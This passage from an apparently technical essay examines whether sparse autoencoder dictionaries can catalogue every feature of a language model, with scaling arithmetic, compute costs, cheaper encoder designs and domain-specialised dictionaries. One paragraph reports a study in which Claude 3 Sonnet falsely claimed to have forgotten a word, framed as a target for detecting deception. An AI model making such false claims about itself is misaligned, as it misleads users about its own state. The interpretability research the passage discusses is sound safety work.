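| 100 million | 12% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 1.2% | 79% |
| 10 billion | 0.12% | 72% |

If 20 features are active on an average token, a catalogue that covers 79% of firings still has no latent for about four of them. If features also occur independently, fewer than 2% of tokens have all their active features in the catalogue. With a billion features, covering 90% of firings takes 119 million latents, and covering 99% takes 808 million.

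Counting firings also treats every feature as equally important. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the importance of latents in an ordinary SAE also follows a power law, but a safety researcher may care about something other than importance on average text. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to coverage, yet it is active about a thousand times when a model processes a trillion tokens.

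### What a hundredfold widening achieves

If the list of features is endless and α is above zero, the uncovered share of activity falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of features that have a latent. The table uses two values of α that Michaud and colleagues took, speculatively, from the scaling of language models, along with the value 0.5 from earlier examples. The last column covers the slow regime, in which manifolds take up most of the new latents. By a formula in their appendix, the uncovered share then falls more slowly, as $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

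| α | Missed with 12 million latents | Missed with 1.2 billion | Reduction | Reduction in the slow regime (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 31% | 22% | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.34 | 0.33% | 0.07% | 4.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.022% | 0.0022% | 10-fold | 5-fold |

With α = 0.5, a dictionary of 12 million latents covers nearly all activity, even though the list of features never ends. But reducing the uncovered share to 1% with α = 0.07 would take about 10²⁸ latents. A real network is unlikely to have that many features, so the tail would have to end or become steeper well before that point.

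### The cost of widening

Under Zipf's law, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to $N$ if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature. Compute per token also grows in proportion to $N$, because a dense encoder compares every activation vector with every latent. Templeton and colleagues note that total compute scales with the product of the number of latents and the number of training steps. Total compute therefore grows roughly as $N^2$.

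Going from 11.7 million alive latents to a billion, an 85-fold increase, would then take about 7,200 times as much compute, assuming the share of dead latents stays the same. A steeper decline in frequency would require even more compute, because the last features are rarer. With α = 0.5, the text must grow as $N^{1.5}$ and compute as $N^{2.5}$, so the same increase in latents would take about 67,000 times as much compute. A steeper decline therefore means that an incomplete catalogue misses less but takes more compute to extend.

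In measurements, the amount of training text needed has grown more slowly. If it grew as $N^{0.65}$, as it did for GPT-4, it would increase about 1,500-fold. But that trend can't continue indefinitely, and it describes when the reconstruction error stops improving, which can happen before an SAE has learned its rarest features.

Running the encoder would itself be a serious obstacle to a complete catalogue. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 70 billion multiplications per token. If its activation vectors have 8,200 dimensions, an encoder with a billion latents needs 8.2 trillion multiplications per token for one layer, more than 100 times as many as the whole model. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. They concluded that the field needed far more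 efficient algorithms.

### Cheaper encoders

One of their suggestions was to divide the dictionary into parts and use only some of them on each token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) built such a dictionary in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. A small router compares the activation vector with one direction per part, or "expert", and sends it to the best match, so only that expert's latents can fire. On GPT-2 Small, these dictionaries often used about a tenth of the compute of ordinary TopK dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

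In principle, this design makes compute grow more slowly with the number of latents, $N$. With $E$ experts, each token requires $E$ comparisons in the router and $N/E$ in the chosen expert. The total is smallest when $E = \sqrt{N}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{N}$. A dictionary with a billion latents would need about 63,000 comparisons per token instead of a billion, and under Zipf's law total compute would grow as $N^{1.5}$ instead of $N^2$.

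However, that would take about 32,000 experts, and Mudide and colleagues tested at most 128. They also found that different experts learned the same features, which wastes width and inflates the latent count. Between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-duplicate (a similarity above 0.9), while ordinary TopK dictionaries had practically none. Some duplication is hard to avoid, because a feature that occurs alongside many others may be needed in several experts.

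In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that duplication could cancel the benefit. At equal compute, a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each did no better than an ordinary dictionary of 768 latents. The experts may have been too small, since those in Mudide and colleagues' equal-compute comparison had 24,576 latents each. When Xu and colleagues used several experts for each token and adjusted the encoder to make latents more distinct, error was 24% lower than in existing expert-based designs.

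Other methods reduce the compute needed for each latent. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) builds latents from pairs of simpler units, and a latent can fire only if both of its units are active. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, three colour units and three shape units would produce nine latents from six encoder directions. The method reduced encoder compute by more than 40%, and explained variance fell by less than 1%. But because the dictionary has combinations built in, its number of latents is even weaker evidence of the number of features.

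*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each latent's direction to a few randomly chosen coordinates. For the language model Qwen2.5-3B, each direction had 7 adjustable values instead of about 2,000. The dictionary needed 293 times fewer decoder values and kept 84% of a dense dictionary's score for preserving the model's predictions. Storage still grows in proportion to the number of latents, but each latent adds much less.

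None of these designs has been tested with anywhere near a billion latents, and all of them still need examples of rare features. Researchers could get those examples from less text by selecting passages where a rare concept appears more often than usual. If the concept were a thousand times as common in those passages, they would need only a thousandth as much text to get the same number of examples.

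### Dictionaries for one domain

Muhamed and colleagues did this for physics, as described in the section on large models. They used only 9,200 tokens of physics text to search general web text for similar passages. Searching by meaning worked better than by keywords, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format. Reranking the passages by their estimated influence on the SAE's training improved results slightly further. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved performance on similar text but hurt it on the other format.

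They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which common features dominate. The tilted version gives more weight to the tokens with the highest loss. For a batch of $B$ tokens with losses $L_1, \dots, L_B$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{tL_j}\right).$$

If three tokens have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5, the average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.7 with $t = 1$ and 4.9 with $t = 10$, so training concentrates on the fourth token. On physics text, a larger tilt produced latents that promoted a greater share of the rare words. Many of these latents also fired more broadly, which helps flag rare concepts but doesn't give each concept its own entry. Noise can also give a token a high loss, so the tilt may lead some latents to fit noise instead of rare features.

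The practical test used a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy separately for men and women in each profession.

| Dictionaries used | Accuracy for the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
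|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of the width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The researchers needed only five biographies to find the 8 million tokens of training text. At full width, specialisation improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the difference. The gap between the narrow dictionaries was larger, but it overstates the benefit because the researchers cut down the general dictionaries without training them further.

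A specialised dictionary does not have to replace the general one. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left a general dictionary unchanged and trained 1,024 extra latents to reconstruct its residual on text from one domain. About five of the extra latents were active on each token in that domain. These are the results for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B:

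| Text | Variance explained by the general dictionary | With 1,024 extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

On general text, explained variance stayed at about 72%. By contrast, retraining the whole dictionary on UN debates raised explained variance there to 85% but lowered it to 52% on general text. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents and training only those also explained 77% of the variance on UN debates, so the gain from the extra latents seems to come mainly from the domain text, not from targeting the residual.

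Sets of extra latents for all three domains also worked well together, so a catalogue could grow one domain at a time, though slowly. At 1,024 latents per domain, a billion features would take nearly a million domains, even if no two domains shared a feature.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* makes the stronger claim that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Its clinical dictionaries, trained from scratch on about 50 million tokens, explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their small residual doesn't establish the claim, because about 94% of the examples come from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and features for a disease that never comes up in the dataset would have no effect on the residual.

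Specialisation also requires someone to choose the domain in advance. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A specialised dictionary can still reveal unexpected concepts within its domain, but not in domains that nobody thought to examine. In one of Templeton and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and a latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers amplified that latent, the model admitted that it could not forget. They said they might not have predicted this latent's involvement, so they might not have chosen internal conflict as a domain for studying deception.

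### Can a dictionary reach the end of the tail?

Olah suggests in his "dark matter" argument, part of Anthropic's July 2024 collection, that the rarest features may stay out of reach. But the network may build many rare concepts from common features, as in the New York City example. There are enough combinations for this, since 10,000 common features can form about 167 billion groups of three.

A dictionary can represent a rare concept this way only if the combined latents preserve enough information to identify it, and those in existing dictionaries may not. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this with Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier on the original activations had an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents scored 0.897 for a TopK dictionary and 0.752 for a ReLU dictionary. The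 comparison favours the classifier, which had more help from labels and was scored on its own training images. The ten classes also aren't rare concepts, so the result doesn't directly test the reply.

Another reply is that the tail must end because the network is finite. Capacity limits are too high to settle the matter, but the amount of training text gives another rough limit. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens and needs ten examples to form a feature. Then no feature can be rarer than one in a trillion tokens. If the most common feature is active on one token in ten, Zipf's law puts the end of the list at 100 billion features, about 8,500 times the number of alive latents in the widest Claude dictionary. With α = 0.5, the list ends at about 22 million features, which is within the range of dictionary widths researchers have already trained.

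Even the shorter list would be hard to complete. The SAE would need 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, as much as the language model itself, for the last feature on the list to appear ten times. Olah could therefore be right that some features are out of reach even if the list is finite. Width and data are both obstacles if α is close to zero, but data is the main one if α is closer to 0.5, in which case selecting text rich in rare features could help a great deal.

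### Three weaker kinds of completeness

Researchers could instead aim to catalogue every feature above a stated frequency, such as one token in a million. They could check the catalogue by drawing a random sample of concepts above the cut-off and looking for a latent for each. If they found one for all 300 concepts sampled, they could be 95% confident that at most 1% of such concepts were missing. They would need to measure how often each concept itself occurs, because absorption can make its latent fire far less often than the concept appears.

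The sample would be limited to concepts that someone can name. Training with several seeds would help find others, since a latent that fires often in one run but has no counterpart in another may represent a feature that the second run missed. Paulo and Belrose found many such latents, although some may reflect different ways of dividing the same features. Even a catalogue that passed both checks could miss a large share of firings. In the Zipf example, a dictionary that contains every feature above its cut-off still misses 21% of them.

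A catalogue could also aim to be complete within a domain. An independent list, such as the index of a medical textbook, would provide concepts to look for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes how latents can match concepts by chance, so the result should be compared with that of an untrained dictionary of the same width. Koriagin and colleagues' method could serve as a further test. If another 1,024 latents trained on the residual explained hardly any more variance on new text from the domain, the catalogue would be missing few of the domain's common features, though it could still be missing rare ones.

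A stated reconstruction error is the easiest aim to check, because researchers can measure it on any new text without naming any concepts. But it is the weakest evidence that the latents match features, and an average can hide much larger errors on some kinds of text. The general dictionary for Qwen leaves 28% of the variance unexplained on general text and 54% on Russian text. A better target would set a limit for each domain, or for nearly every token. If 3 million randomly chosen tokens all stayed within a per-token limit, researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about one token in a million exceeds it.

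A limit on individual tokens could also flag activations that the catalogue fails to explain. It would work best for strong features. If 60 equally strong features are active and one has no latent, the missing feature adds less than 2% to the unexplained share, which would be hard to notice when the dictionary already leaves 20% or 30% unexplained. As Muhamed and colleagues point out, the error also doesn't show which kind of rare feature is missing, so someone would still have to work out the cause each time.
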